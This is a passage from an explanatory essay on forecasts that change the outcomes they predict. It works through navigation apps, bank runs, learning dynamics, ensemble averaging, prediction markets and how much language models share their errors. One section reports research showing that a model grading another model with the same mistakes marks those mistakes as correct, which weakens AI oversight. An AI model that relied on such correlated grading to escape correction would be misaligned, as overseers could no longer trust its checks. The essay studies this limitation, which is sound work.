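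After each trip, every app adopts the observed travel time as its next forecast, which minimizes squared error on the latest data. The forecast that comes true is a/(1 + L). If all the forecasts are d minutes above that value, the travel time falls Ld minutes below it, and so do the next forecasts. Each retraining therefore multiplies the deviation by −L. The table shows what happens when every app starts one minute too high. The value of a is chosen in each case so that the correct forecast is 30 minutes.

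| Retrainings | Forecast, four apps (L = 0.8) | Forecast, five apps (L = 1) | Forecast, six apps (L = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| 1 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 28.8 |
| 2 | 30.6 | 31.0 | 31.4 |
| 3 | 29.5 | 29.0 | 28.3 |
| 4 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 32.1 |
| 10 | 30.1 | 31.0 | 36.2 |

With four apps the forecasts settle, with five they alternate for ever, and with six they diverge. All the apps use the same rule, and any one of them would settle almost at once if it were the only one on the road. A correct forecast of 30 minutes exists in all three cases, as the 1954 theorem guarantees, but the six apps move further from it as they keep correcting their forecasts.

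Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this condition in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, whose examples include competing navigation apps. For each forecaster, they calculate εβ/γ, where ε measures how sensitive its data are to everyone's forecasts taken together. If the squares of these values add up to less than 1, there is exactly one stable combination of forecasts, and simultaneous retraining converges to it.

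For equally influential apps, the result is L. If all n apps raise their forecasts by one minute, the travel time changes by 0.2n minutes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance between the old and new lists of forecasts is √n, so the sensitivity is 0.2n/√n, or 0.2√n. Squaring this gives 0.04n, summing over the n apps gives 0.04n², and taking the square root gives 0.2n, which is L.

The condition guarantees convergence but is sometimes stricter than necessary. Suppose one app has an influence of 0.7 and nine others have 0.01 each. Total influence is 0.79, so the forecasts settle, although the formula of Narang and colleagues gives about 2.2.

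Each app that adds influence makes the condition harder to meet. But if each driver consults only one app, a new app may just take users from the others. If total influence stays at 0.8, ten apps have 0.08 each, and adding more does not make the condition harder to meet. The number of AI forecasters is therefore a poor guide to stability unless one also knows whether new forecasters make people act on forecasts more.

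Experimenters have built the same equation into laboratory markets. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) put language models into a market first designed for human participants, in which firms that expect a high price produce more and so bring the price down. The slope of the response is 20/21, or about 0.95. At that slope, the price settles when forecasters repeat the last price, but slowly enough for researchers to observe, because a deviation takes about 14 rounds to halve.

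### Small steps and chaos

The six apps overshoot because each one closes the whole gap between its forecast and the last outcome, and the other five do the same. Suppose instead that each closes only a fraction η of the gap. An app that was d minutes too high keeps (1 − η)d of its deviation and adds a correction of −ηLd, so

new deviation = [1 − η(1 + L)] × old deviation

The group settles if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which requires η to be below 2/(1 + L). For six apps, η must be below 0.91. If the six apps close half the gap each time, the factor is −0.1, and they settle much faster than four apps that close all of it.

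A step size that suits a small group can be too large for a bigger one. Closing half the gap stops working once L reaches 3, as it does with 15 apps that each have an influence of 0.2. To choose a safe step size, a developer therefore has to estimate every app's influence, and that estimate becomes outdated as competitors arrive.

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, proved that steps of a fixed size can produce behaviour less orderly than a growing oscillation. In their model, as in the road example, the outcome falls when forecasts rise. Each forecaster divides a total weight of 1 among several features of the data, such as economic indicators. After each round, it multiplies every weight by a factor that depends on how changing that weight would have affected its loss, then rescales the weights to restore that total. A learning rate, also written η, sets the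 size of these changes.

Under some technical conditions, the forecasters converge to the stable point if their learning rates are small enough. But with two features and any fixed learning rate shared by all the forecasters, the dynamics are chaotic when total influence exceeds a level that Piliouras and Yu call the carrying capacity. Chaotic here means that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. The system also has cycles of every length. In practice, a tiny difference in where the forecasters begin makes their later forecasts unpredictable.

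Deviations can grow without limit in the linear example but not in this model, because a weight has to stay between 0 and 1. A large overshoot instead leads to an irregular return. Piliouras and Yu simulated a group with L at 14, a learning rate η of 0.05 and a stable weight of 0.7 on the first feature. Under their equation, this weight starts at 0.2 and moves to 0.998, then 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47. The forecasting loss was just as erratic, and the chaos persisted when the forecasters had only noisy estimates of how to improve. For small deviations, the model behaves like the linear one, and the group settles if η(1 + L) stays below a constant, about 0.48 in this simulation. At a learning rate of 0.05, the group becomes unstable when L passes about 8.5.

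The theorem applies most directly to a monoculture, because its proof covers forecasters that start with the same weights and share a learning rate. These forecasters remain identical, so they act like one forecaster with the whole group's influence. Copies of one AI model might come close to this. The proof does not show whether forecasters with different starting weights and learning rates would become chaotic at the same level of influence.

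The numbers in the simulation are also extreme. A total influence of 14 would mean that raising every forecast by one minute shortened the trip by 14 minutes. Piliouras and Yu introduce their question with hedge funds, but these funds' trades usually push prices toward the forecast rather than away from it.

### Forecasts that confirm themselves

At the bank, too, the outcome moves toward the forecast, so the sign in the equation changes:

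chance of a run = a + L × mean forecast

Each retraining now multiplies a deviation by L. If L is below 1, the forecasts approach the correct value without oscillating. If L is above 1, they move away from it in one direction. With a at 4% and L at 1.2, forecasters who first publish 0% reach 100% after ten retrainings.

Smaller steps do not prevent this when L exceeds 1. If forecasters close a fraction η of the gap, the factor becomes 1 + η(L − 1), which is still greater than 1 for every positive η. Smaller steps can therefore stabilise the navigation apps but only delay the bank run.

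Palacio-Vera traces the contrast to two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding traffic, while "trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. In that model, a group with a substantial share of hermits has a stable equilibrium. If everyone is a tracker, expectations are self-fulfilling, and a forecast that everyone believes can come true even if it would have been wrong had nobody heard it.

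Self-confirming forecasts can do damage even when L is below 1 and the forecasts settle. If L is 0.8 and a is 4%, the correct forecast is 20%. Suppose all the forecasters share a bias and publish a figure five percentage points above the risk they learn from the data. They first publish 25%, which raises the chance of a run to 24%. They learn the new level and publish 29%, and the chance rises to 27.2%. The process ends with a forecast of 45% and a real chance of 40%.

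In general, write y for the chance of a run and b for the shared bias. The forecasters publish y + b, so

y = a + L(y + b), and therefore y = a/(1 − L) + Lb/(1 − L)

The first term is the correct forecast when there is no bias. The second, Lb/(1 − L), is how far the bias moves the outcome. At L = 0.8 it is four times the bias, so a bias of 0.05 moves the outcome by 0.20.

The recorded error is still b, as it would be if depositors ignored the forecasts, because the extra 20 points of risk are in both the forecast and the outcome.

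The same calculation for the road has 1 + L in the denominator in place of 1 − L. A shared bias there moves the outcome the opposite way, and by less than the bias itself whatever the value of L:

| Total influence L | Displacement, self-confirming | Displacement, self-defeating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25b | −0.17b |
| 0.5 | 1b | −0.33b |
| 0.8 | 4b | −0.44b |
| 0.95 | 19b | −0.49b |

Competition for accuracy may do little to stop the drift when small errors barely reduce forecasters' pay. *Machine Spirits* (2026) placed six language-model forecasters in an artificial asset market for 50 periods. Expected dividends justify a price of 60, and higher forecasts raise the actual price. A forecaster's pay falls with the square of its error and reaches zero at an error of 7, so an error of 1 loses it about 2% of the maximum. If the price in such a market rose by 20/21 of a unit whenever all the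 forecasts rose by one unit, a shared bias would shift the price by 20 times the size of the bias. Six forecasters who all aimed one unit too high could then hold the price at 80 while giving up about 2% of their maximum pay.

A constant bias is fairly easy to correct. Forecasters whose forecasts run five points above the observed frequency can subtract five points, and if they all do so, the displacement disappears. Errors that change from question to question are harder to remove. A base model might overestimate the danger at banks with one kind of problem and underestimate it at banks with another, so that its average error is zero and subtracting a constant would not help.

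For errors like these, the displacement depends on how similar the forecasters are. Suppose ten of them each have a typical error of 0.1, and L is again 0.8. By the variance formula, their average typically misses by 0.032 if their errors are independent and by 0.085 if ρ is 0.7. Feedback multiplies these errors by four, so the outcome is displaced by about 0.13 for the independent group and 0.34 for the similar one. Each forecaster's own record looks the same in both groups.

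These figures are close to a worst case because they assume that the forecasters keep revising on each question until nothing changes, and that the public responds every time. If the forecasters publish only once, starting from the correct level plus their errors, the outcome moves by L times the average error, or about 0.03 and 0.07. Probabilities also cannot go below 0 or above 1, so a typical displacement of 0.34 around a risk of 20% is impossible, though prices can move further.

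### Estimating total influence

For most questions nobody knows L, and an ordinary record of forecasts and outcomes may not reveal it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) explains that a forecasting model usually gives the same forecast whenever it receives the same evidence, so the effect of the forecast is hard to separate from the effect of the evidence. Suppose a model publishes 20% for every bank that shows a certain warning sign, and 16% of those banks suffer a run. The record fits equally well whether the underlying risk is 4% and the forecast adds 12 points, or the risk is 16% whatever anyone publishes.

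Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify conditions under which the two effects can be separated, provided that someone has stored the forecasts along with the evidence and the outcomes. One condition is that the forecasts are rounded or sorted into categories. Two banks with almost identical evidence may then receive quite different forecasts, and any abrupt difference in their outcomes is probably due to the forecast. Another is that the forecasts include some randomness. If the model published 18% for some of the banks and 22% for others, chosen at random, an L of 0.6 would make the rate of runs 2.4 percentage points higher in the second group. But runs vary a lot by chance, and each group would need roughly 1,900 banks for that difference to be twice its standard error. Such experiments are not feasible for rare events such as bank runs and wars, but they are more practical for travel times,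 which apps forecast millions of times a day.

Not knowing L is a particular problem when a widely used model changes. A new version learns from outcomes that the old version's forecasts helped to produce. If its forecasts are ten points higher, the outcome shifts by ten points times the combined influence of the forecasters that switch to it. Suppose there are four forecasters, each with an influence of 0.2. If one switches alone, the outcome moves by two points. If all four use the same base model and the vendor replaces it for all of them at once, the outcome moves by eight points.

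## The view that learning, competition and averaging correct errors

The six navigation apps moved away from the correct forecast because each one copied only the latest travel time. If each app instead forecasts the average travel time of all trips so far, and the first forecast is one minute too high, the six apps forecast 31.0, 28.8, 30.1, 30.0 and 30.0 minutes. They then stay at 30.0, even though their total influence is still 1.2.

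The optimistic view is that forecasters learn from outcomes, averaging cancels part of their errors, and people who notice a shared mistake can make money by betting against it.

### Learning without regret

Averaging past trips works because each new trip counts for less than the one before. After t trips, an app closes 1/t of the gap between its forecast and the latest outcome. Deviations shrink once this fraction is below 2/(1 + L), which eventually happens for any L because 1/t keeps falling. With 15 apps and L at 3, an error of 1 minute becomes −3 minutes, then 3, −1 and 0. But the error can grow very large before it shrinks. With L at 14, the same rule would in theory turn an error of 1 minute into one of 3,432 minutes before the apps settled.

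The averaging rule is a simple case of no-regret learning. A forecaster's regret after T rounds is

Regret(T) = total loss of the models it deployed − total loss of the best single fixed model on the same data

Learning is no-regret if Regret(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows. Several standard methods achieve this even if an adversary picks each round's data after seeing the model. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a model by small corrections, is one of them if the corrections shrink over time. The forecasters that became chaotic in the last section kept a fixed learning rate.

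Farina and Perdomo proved that if every forecaster uses no-regret learning, the mixture of all the models deployed so far approaches performative stability. Using the mixture means picking a past round at random and deploying that round's models. On the resulting data, no forecaster could have done noticeably better with any single fixed model.

The proof compares one forecaster's deployed models with an arbitrary fixed alternative. Let e_t be the deployed model's expected loss in round t minus the alternative's, both on the data that the deployed models bring about. The mixture is stable if the average of e_t is no more than slightly above zero for every alternative. The forecaster never observes e_t. It observes a_t, the same difference on the data that actually arrive. So split the average in two:

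average of e_t = average of a_t + average of (e_t − a_t)

No-regret learning keeps the first term at or below Regret(T)/T. The second term is sampling noise. The forecaster fixes its model before the data arrive, so the expected value of e_t − a_t, given everything that happened before, is zero. The running total of these differences is a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Its expected value is zero and its typical size grows only about as fast as √T, so after dividing by T it shrinks toward zero as T grows.

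This argument does not restrict how the data respond to the models, so it still holds when the response is abrupt or strong. To cover several forecasters, one repeats the argument for each and treats the others as part of that forecaster's environment. The guarantee holds for any number of forecasters, whereas the conditions for the earlier guarantee for competing forecasters became harder to satisfy with each forecaster that added influence.

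### Why a mixture is easier to find than a single model

A stable mixture also avoids a computational obstacle. Retraining is guaranteed to converge if the ratio εβ/γ from the last section is below 1. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once the ratio is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable single model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Such an equilibrium always exists, but computer scientists doubt that any efficient method can find one in every game.

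The reason is that a stable model is a fixed point, and a designer of hard problems can hide almost any fixed point inside a forecasting problem. Let x be a long list of forecasts and T(x) a continuous function whose fixed point is hard to find. Suppose that publishing x produces the outcomes

(1 − λ)x + λT(x)

for some small λ. The outcomes match the forecasts only where T(x) = x, so anyone who can find a stable forecast can solve the original problem. A small λ also keeps the outcomes from moving much more than the forecasts do, which is why the difficulty starts so close to 1. In the worst case, any procedure that works by retraining needs a number of retrainings that grows exponentially with the length of the list. The bank and the road are easy by comparison, because each has only one number to find, and a developer could search for the point where forecast and outcome meet by repeatedly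 halving the interval that contains it.

A mixture of models can be stable even if none of them is a fixed point, meaning a model that reproduces itself. The mixture is stable as long as no fixed alternative beats it as a whole on the pooled data. Similarly, in game theory, players who use no-regret learning quickly reach a looser kind of equilibrium, even in games whose Nash equilibria are hard to find.

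Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that when influence is weak enough for εβ/γ to be at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture gives a single stable model. Their result includes the borderline value of 1, at which the five navigation apps alternated forever.

### Stable mixtures that forecast badly

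A stable solution can still be inaccurate. In the earlier example where the forecast always fails, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. A developer who starts at 0 and then averages past outcomes forecasts 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. The forecasts approach 1/2 while the outcomes keep flipping, so the squared error approaches 0.25, the same as for someone who answers 50% to every question. The mixture is stable because no fixed forecast does better against a record of half ones and half zeros. In this example, no other forecast could have a lower error. In other cases, a stable solution can be much worse than the best possible one, and Farina and Perdomo cite cases in which it has the highest loss of all.

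The guarantee also covers the mixture over time, not the latest model. If the developer stopped at 3/7 and left that model in place, the outcome would be 1 every time, and a model that forecast 1 would easily beat it.

Learning does little about self-confirming forecasts either. In the nervous-depositor example, with L at 1.2, forecasters who copied the latest outcome went from predicting a 0% chance of a run to predicting 100% in ten retrainings. If they average all past outcomes instead, the chance of a run takes about 2,000 retrainings to reach 100%. That delay could be very valuable, but the forecasters still end up making a run certain while keeping an excellent record of accuracy.

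Someone also has to deploy many models before the mixture is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any fixed model. For one forecast between 0 and 1 under squared error, Farina and Perdomo's bound on how much a fixed model could beat the mixture is (1 + ln T)/T after T deployments. That is 0.33 after ten deployments, 0.056 after a hundred and 0.008 after a thousand. In their follow-up, they note that a large social media platform may manage only a few dozen deployments a year. At three dozen a year, the bound takes about 21 years to fall to 0.01.

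Their new algorithm needs far fewer deployments when the target is strict, roughly d × log(1/target), where d is the number of adjustable parameters. This suits small models better than language models, which have billions of parameters. The algorithms in both papers also assume a convex loss, one shaped like a single valley, which neural networks do not have.

Developers of language models do not follow such a schedule. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies seldom retrain the underlying models, so forecasting systems depend on search for recent news. As one baseline, the paper tested OpenAI's o3, which had learned nothing about events after May 2024, on markets that closed in April and May 2025. The theorem therefore has little bearing on the base models that AI forecasters share. It applies better to the small parts of a system that a company can refit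 after every outcome, such as the formula that turns a model's raw answer into a published probability.

### The gain from averaging

Averaging needs no retraining and works on a single question. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, gave an exact formula for its benefit under squared error. Let p_i be one member's forecast, m the average forecast and y the outcome. Each member's error has two parts:

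p_i − y = (p_i − m) + (m − y)

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is 2(m − y) times the average of (p_i − m), which is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. Rearranging what remains gives

(m − y)² = average of (p_i − y)² − average of (p_i − m)²

The group's error equals its members' average error minus their disagreement. Suppose two forecasters put 60% and 80% on an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each is ten points from the group forecast of 70%, so their disagreement is 0.1² = 0.01, and the group's error is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09.

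Disagreement can never be negative, so the group is never worse than its average member on any question, even when the members are biased. Disagreement also does not depend on the outcome, so an observer can measure it before the event. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the identity to AI forecasters and notes that it extends to the logarithmic score. The general version in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that this extension requires a different kind of average. For the logarithmic score, the group forecast comes from averaging the members' log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of their probabilities. In the example, this gives 71.0% instead of 70%, and the group's loss is 0.342, compared with 0.367 for the average member.

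Krogh and Vedelsby were well aware of monoculture, although they did not use the word. A million identical networks, they wrote, contain no more information than one. Combining their identity with the variance formula for correlated forecasters shows how much a group loses through similarity. If N forecasters have error variance σ² and correlation ρ, their expected disagreement is

σ²(1 − ρ)(N − 1)/N

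For ten forecasters, this is 90% of the typical member's squared error if ρ is 0, and 27% if ρ is 0.7.

Making forecasters disagree more does not necessarily reduce the group's error. If the 60% and 80% forecasts were changed to 50% and 90%, disagreement would rise from 0.01 to 0.04, but the average member's error would rise from 0.10 to 0.13, and the group's error would stay at 0.09. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, repeats a warning from earlier critics that the three quantities cannot vary independently, so the identity alone does not show that a more diverse group would be more accurate.

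### Crowds of language models

The first well-known crowd of language models was about as accurate as a crowd of human forecasters. From October 2023 to January 2024, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, put 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament to twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. They compared the median of the models' forecasts with the median of the tournament's 925 human participants. The models had a Brier score of 0.20 and the humans 0.19, a difference well within chance.

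With 31 questions, chance could explain a wide range of results. Schoenegger and colleagues also tested whether the two crowds were equivalent, and the crowds passed, but the test tolerated a difference of 0.081. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, which is only 0.06 worse than the humans and so within that tolerance.

The twelve models scored about 0.23 on average, so the crowd beat its typical member. But GPT-4 alone did better than the crowd, scoring 0.15. The identity does not guarantee that the crowd will beat its best member, and averaging in eleven weaker models can easily make a strong forecaster's predictions worse. The models also shared a bias that averaging could not remove. Their forecasts averaged 57%, while only 45% of the events happened.

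One argument for averaging a crowd's forecasts is that its best member is easier to identify afterwards than beforehand. GPT-4's lead over most of the other models was not statistically significant, and even a capable judge can fail to pick the best forecast on a given question. Alur and colleagues ran their system ten times on each ForecastBench question. A single run scored about 0.118 (lower is better), and the average of the ten forecasts scored 0.114. When a language model read all ten and chose the best, it scored 0.119, no real improvement on a single run. The model helped only when it could look up the facts on which the runs disagreed, which brought the score to 0.1125.

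Averaging ten runs gained little, as one would expect when the forecasts all come from the same model. By the identity, disagreement among the runs removed only about 4% of the average error. Alur and colleagues also found that the runs all tended to give forecasts too close to 50%. They corrected this with a fixed formula that moves every forecast away from 50%, and their final system scored 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for the median superforecaster.

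Averaging forecasts from newer models can still give poor results. Douven asked 15 of these models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, about questions from the prediction site Manifold, without letting them search the web. On the 94 questions that closed after all the models' training data ended, the plain average had a loss of 0.313, considerably worse than answering 50% every time. A formula that learned a weight for each model from older questions had a loss of 0.241, barely better than answering 50%. Without news, the models had little information to pool. Human traders had access to news, and on Douven's larger set of questions, the plain average had about twice the loss of the market price at the newest models' training cutoff.

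### Betting against a shared mistake

A market can offer what an average cannot, a guarantee against its best member. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, studied traders who follow the Kelly rule, which stakes the share of one's wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. If traders ignore their own effect on the price, the price equals the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. After each question, a trader who believed p when the price was m has wealth multiplied by

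- p/m if the event happens
- (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it does not

Accurate traders become richer, and their beliefs count for more in the next price.

Suppose that ten traders start with equal wealth. Nine use the same AI model, which gives a 20% probability to a kind of event that happens 40% of the time. The tenth uses a better model, which gives it 40%. The price starts at 22%, close to the shared mistake. But the tenth trader gradually gains on the others, and after about 21 questions typically owns half the money. By then the price is 30%, and it keeps rising toward 40%.

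Beygelzimer and colleagues put a limit on the total cost of the delay. Let total wealth be 1, and let a trader start with a share w. If the market's total logarithmic loss is A and the trader's is B, the formulas above imply that the trader ends up with w × e^(A − B). No trader can own more than everything, so this is at most 1, and therefore

A ≤ B + ln(1/w)

For the tenth trader, ln(1/w) is 2.3. The market's total loss therefore exceeds that trader's by at most 2.3, however many questions follow. This is the loss from a single 10% forecast on an event that happens. The proof is valid for any sequence of outcomes, including outcomes that are affected by the prices.

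The theorem helps only if some trader has a better view. If all ten use the same flawed model, the best trader is as wrong as the others, no money changes hands, and the guarantee does not make the price more accurate. A lone dissenter also needs capital and time. Someone who starts with a thousandth of the wealth would need about 66 questions of the same kind to own half of it, and the price on the first question would be 20.02%. That may be good enough for daily questions about the weather or share prices, but wars and bank failures do not come in such long series.

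Dissenters may also bet less than their beliefs justify. Many traders stake only a fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends, and Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to betting the full Kelly amount on a weighted average of one's own belief and the market price. A dissenter who assumes that the price probably reflects some useful information therefore has less effect on it.

Feedback changes which errors traders can profit from correcting. In the earlier bank example with L at 0.8, a shared bias of five points led forecasters to publish 45% and raised the real chance of a run to 40%, when unbiased forecasts would have kept it at 20%. Traders in that market make money by betting that the chance is 40% and lose it by betting on 20%, the risk without the bias. Competition can still correct the error, because each bet that moves the published figure toward the real risk also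 lowers that risk, which lets the next trader move the figure further. But this works only if profits of a few points are enough to attract traders, and if depositors calm down as readily as they panicked. With L above 1, a forecast of 100% comes true, so there may be no profit in correcting it.

### AI forecasts and market prices

For AI to correct a market, its forecasts have to contain something that the price does not. Alur and colleagues, who work at the hedge fund Bridgewater, tested this with 322 actively traded markets on politics, economics and technology. They asked their system for a forecast at five dates in the life of each market, 1,610 in all. Then they looked for the weighted average of forecast and price with the lowest Brier score:

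| | Weight in the combination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.33 | 0.126 |
| Market price | 0.67 | 0.111 |
| Both combined | | 0.106 |

The AI was clearly less accurate than the market, but combining their forecasts still improved on the market alone. The two sources had a weighted average loss of about 0.116 with these weights, so by the weighted form of Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, their disagreement must have reduced the combined loss by about 0.010. This implies that the AI and the market were typically about 20 percentage points apart, and that their errors must often have pointed in different directions.

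The 95% interval for the AI's weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47, so a contribution of zero is unlikely. The interval may be somewhat too narrow, because the five questions about each market share one outcome. In tests on past events, search results can also leak information from after the forecast date. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of their results did, though on ForecastBench the score barely changed even under pessimistic assumptions about these leaks. On a smaller set of 76 ForecastBench questions, the AI instead did better than the market, scoring 0.075 against 0.097 (lower is better), and averaging the price into its forecast made it slightly worse. But the AI was given the market price before it answered these questions, so its forecast already included much of the price's information. Without the price, it scored 0.085.

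Later work supports the main result. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) combined four open models with forecasts from markets, human crowds and statistical methods on 4,974 questions. The best model alone had a 25% higher loss than the existing forecasts, but the combination improved on those forecasts by 3.35%. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also reports a gain from combining model forecasts with prices from markets where people bet on which words someone will say.

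Tiwari and colleagues derive when such a combination helps. Let g be the existing forecast, f the model's forecast, y the outcome, A the average of (f − g)², and M the average of (f − g)(g − y). The best weight on the model is −M/A, and it lowers the Brier loss by M²/A. A model that disagrees at random adds nothing, because M is then zero, so its disagreement has to be related to the existing forecast's errors. The models added most where few people had traded or forecast. Their contribution fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072, when they saw the existing forecast before giving their own.

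These gains show that AI can correct prices, at least when most of the money behind those prices is bet using other sources of information. AI traders can now do this on their own. *Prediction Arena* (2026) describes agents that search all of Polymarket for contracts worth buying. As more traders rely on similar models, prices come to reflect the models' view, including their shared mistakes. The same AI then has less to add, and traders with money and a different source of information are left to correct the remaining errors.

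## How much error models share once question difficulty is counted

Averages and markets can correct a mistake only if some forecasters do not make it. Begin and colleagues measured their correlation of 0.70 between copies of one small model. Several research groups have compared models from rival companies and found that nearly every pair fails together more often than it would by chance. But some questions are hard for all models, and researchers disagree about how much of the shared failure that explains.

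### Agreement on wrong answers

Two good models often agree simply because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. They took the answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
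|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The random rates differ because HELM's questions have three wrong options, while most of Hugging Face's have nine. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed at a higher rate than random. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

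Pairs from the same company agreed more, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Accuracy mattered more on HELM. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two HELM models from different companies choose the same wrong answer 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. If this continues, better models will also be more alike in their failures. But the pattern may simply be due to weak models making many careless errors, which scatter across the wrong options, while strong models fail mostly on questions where one wrong option is very tempting.

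Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, counted agreement on all questions and then subtracted what the models' accuracy would produce by chance. Their measure, CAPA, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and each question has k options, chance agreement is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1)

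The first term covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers questions on which both happen to choose the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probability a model gives each option, so a 51–49 split counts differently from a 99–1 split. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. It rose more steeply among models trained to follow instructions, which fits the evidence that preference training makes answers more alike.

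Shared errors also distort how models grade each other, because a model that makes the same mistake as the one it is grading will mark the mistake as correct. Goel and colleagues had one Qwen model grade a smaller Qwen model and a larger Llama model. The grader marked 71% of the smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of the Llama model's, but on the multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored higher, 51% to 41%. This is a risk for forecasting systems such as Cassi's, in which one model weighs the reasoning of others.

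Majority voting does not necessarily improve accuracy either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore not enough to support the paper's conclusion that the group had the answer but could not identify it.

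### What counts as chance

Both measures of chance treat all questions as equally hard. Suppose two models are always right on half of a test. On the other half, each is right 40% of the time, independently of the other, and spreads its errors evenly over three wrong options. Each model's overall accuracy is 70%, so by chance they would both be right 49% of the time and choose the same wrong option 3% of the time, for 52% agreement. Their actual agreement is 100% on the easy half and 28% on the hard half, which averages 64%. CAPA is therefore 0.25, entirely because the two halves differ in difficulty.

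Counting only the questions that both models get wrong does not avoid the problem. If each HELM question had one tempting wrong option that attracted about 75% of all errors, models that erred independently would choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the rate Kim and colleagues observed. They acknowledge that neither their measure nor CAPA accounts for hard questions or for wrong answers that are nearly right.

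With probability forecasts, the shared outcome itself adds to the correlation between models' errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 Metaculus questions that closed between 2019 and 2025. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was either 1 or 0. The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. By the variance formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro, who puts the figure at 1.3, describes them as a single oracle with some noise.

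Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have errors with a correlation of exactly 1, because both are 50 points too low whenever an event happens and 50 points too high whenever it does not. The correlation is also 1 if one always answers 30% and the other always answers 60%. Spiro compares 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions, so it cannot show how much correlation the outcomes alone would produce on these.

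The Metaculus crowd offers a rough baseline, because it forecast the same events. A model's error can be split in two:

model − outcome = (crowd − outcome) + (model − crowd)

The first part, the crowd's own error, is the same for all three models. Its average square is the crowd's Brier score, 0.084. After their average biases are subtracted, the models' errors have a variance of about 0.16, so a correlation of 0.77 implies a covariance of about 0.125. If the crowd's errors are unrelated to the models' departures from the crowd, 0.084 of that covariance comes from outcomes that also surprised the crowd. The remaining 0.041 is covariance between the models' departures, which have a variance of about 0.078 and therefore a correlation of roughly 0.5. The three models would then still be worth only about 1.5 independent forecasters. Some of this remaining correlation may come from news the models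 lacked, since the crowd could follow events while a question was open and the models received only its title and background.

The models had probably seen some of the outcomes in training, which adds further uncertainty. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models were right with more than 95% confidence, and the average correlation without them was 0.78. This filter misses questions whose outcomes leaked to only one or two models. Such partial leaks could lower the correlation, because a model that has memorized the outcome does not share the others' error. Douven found that models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions that closed before their training data ended, and that removing these questions changed the ranking of models considerably.

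### Whether people have picked up the models' errors

Spiro's second study looked for signs that human forecasters had begun to follow the models. It used 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT launched on November 30, 2022. Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November with its first after January. The crowd tended to move toward the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20, but it also moved toward the truth, as the models' forecasts did. After Spiro adjusted for this, a model forecast ten points above the crowd's was associated with a rise of only 0.2 points in the crowd's forecast (95% interval −0.3 to +0.7).

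The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and Spiro estimates that it would take about 500 questions to do so reliably. Influence is also hard to detect because the study covers only about two months of ChatGPT use, by unusually skilled forecasters. The models whose influence it measures, such as GPT-4o, did not exist in early 2023, so nobody could have consulted them. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much people copy AI forecasts in late 2026.

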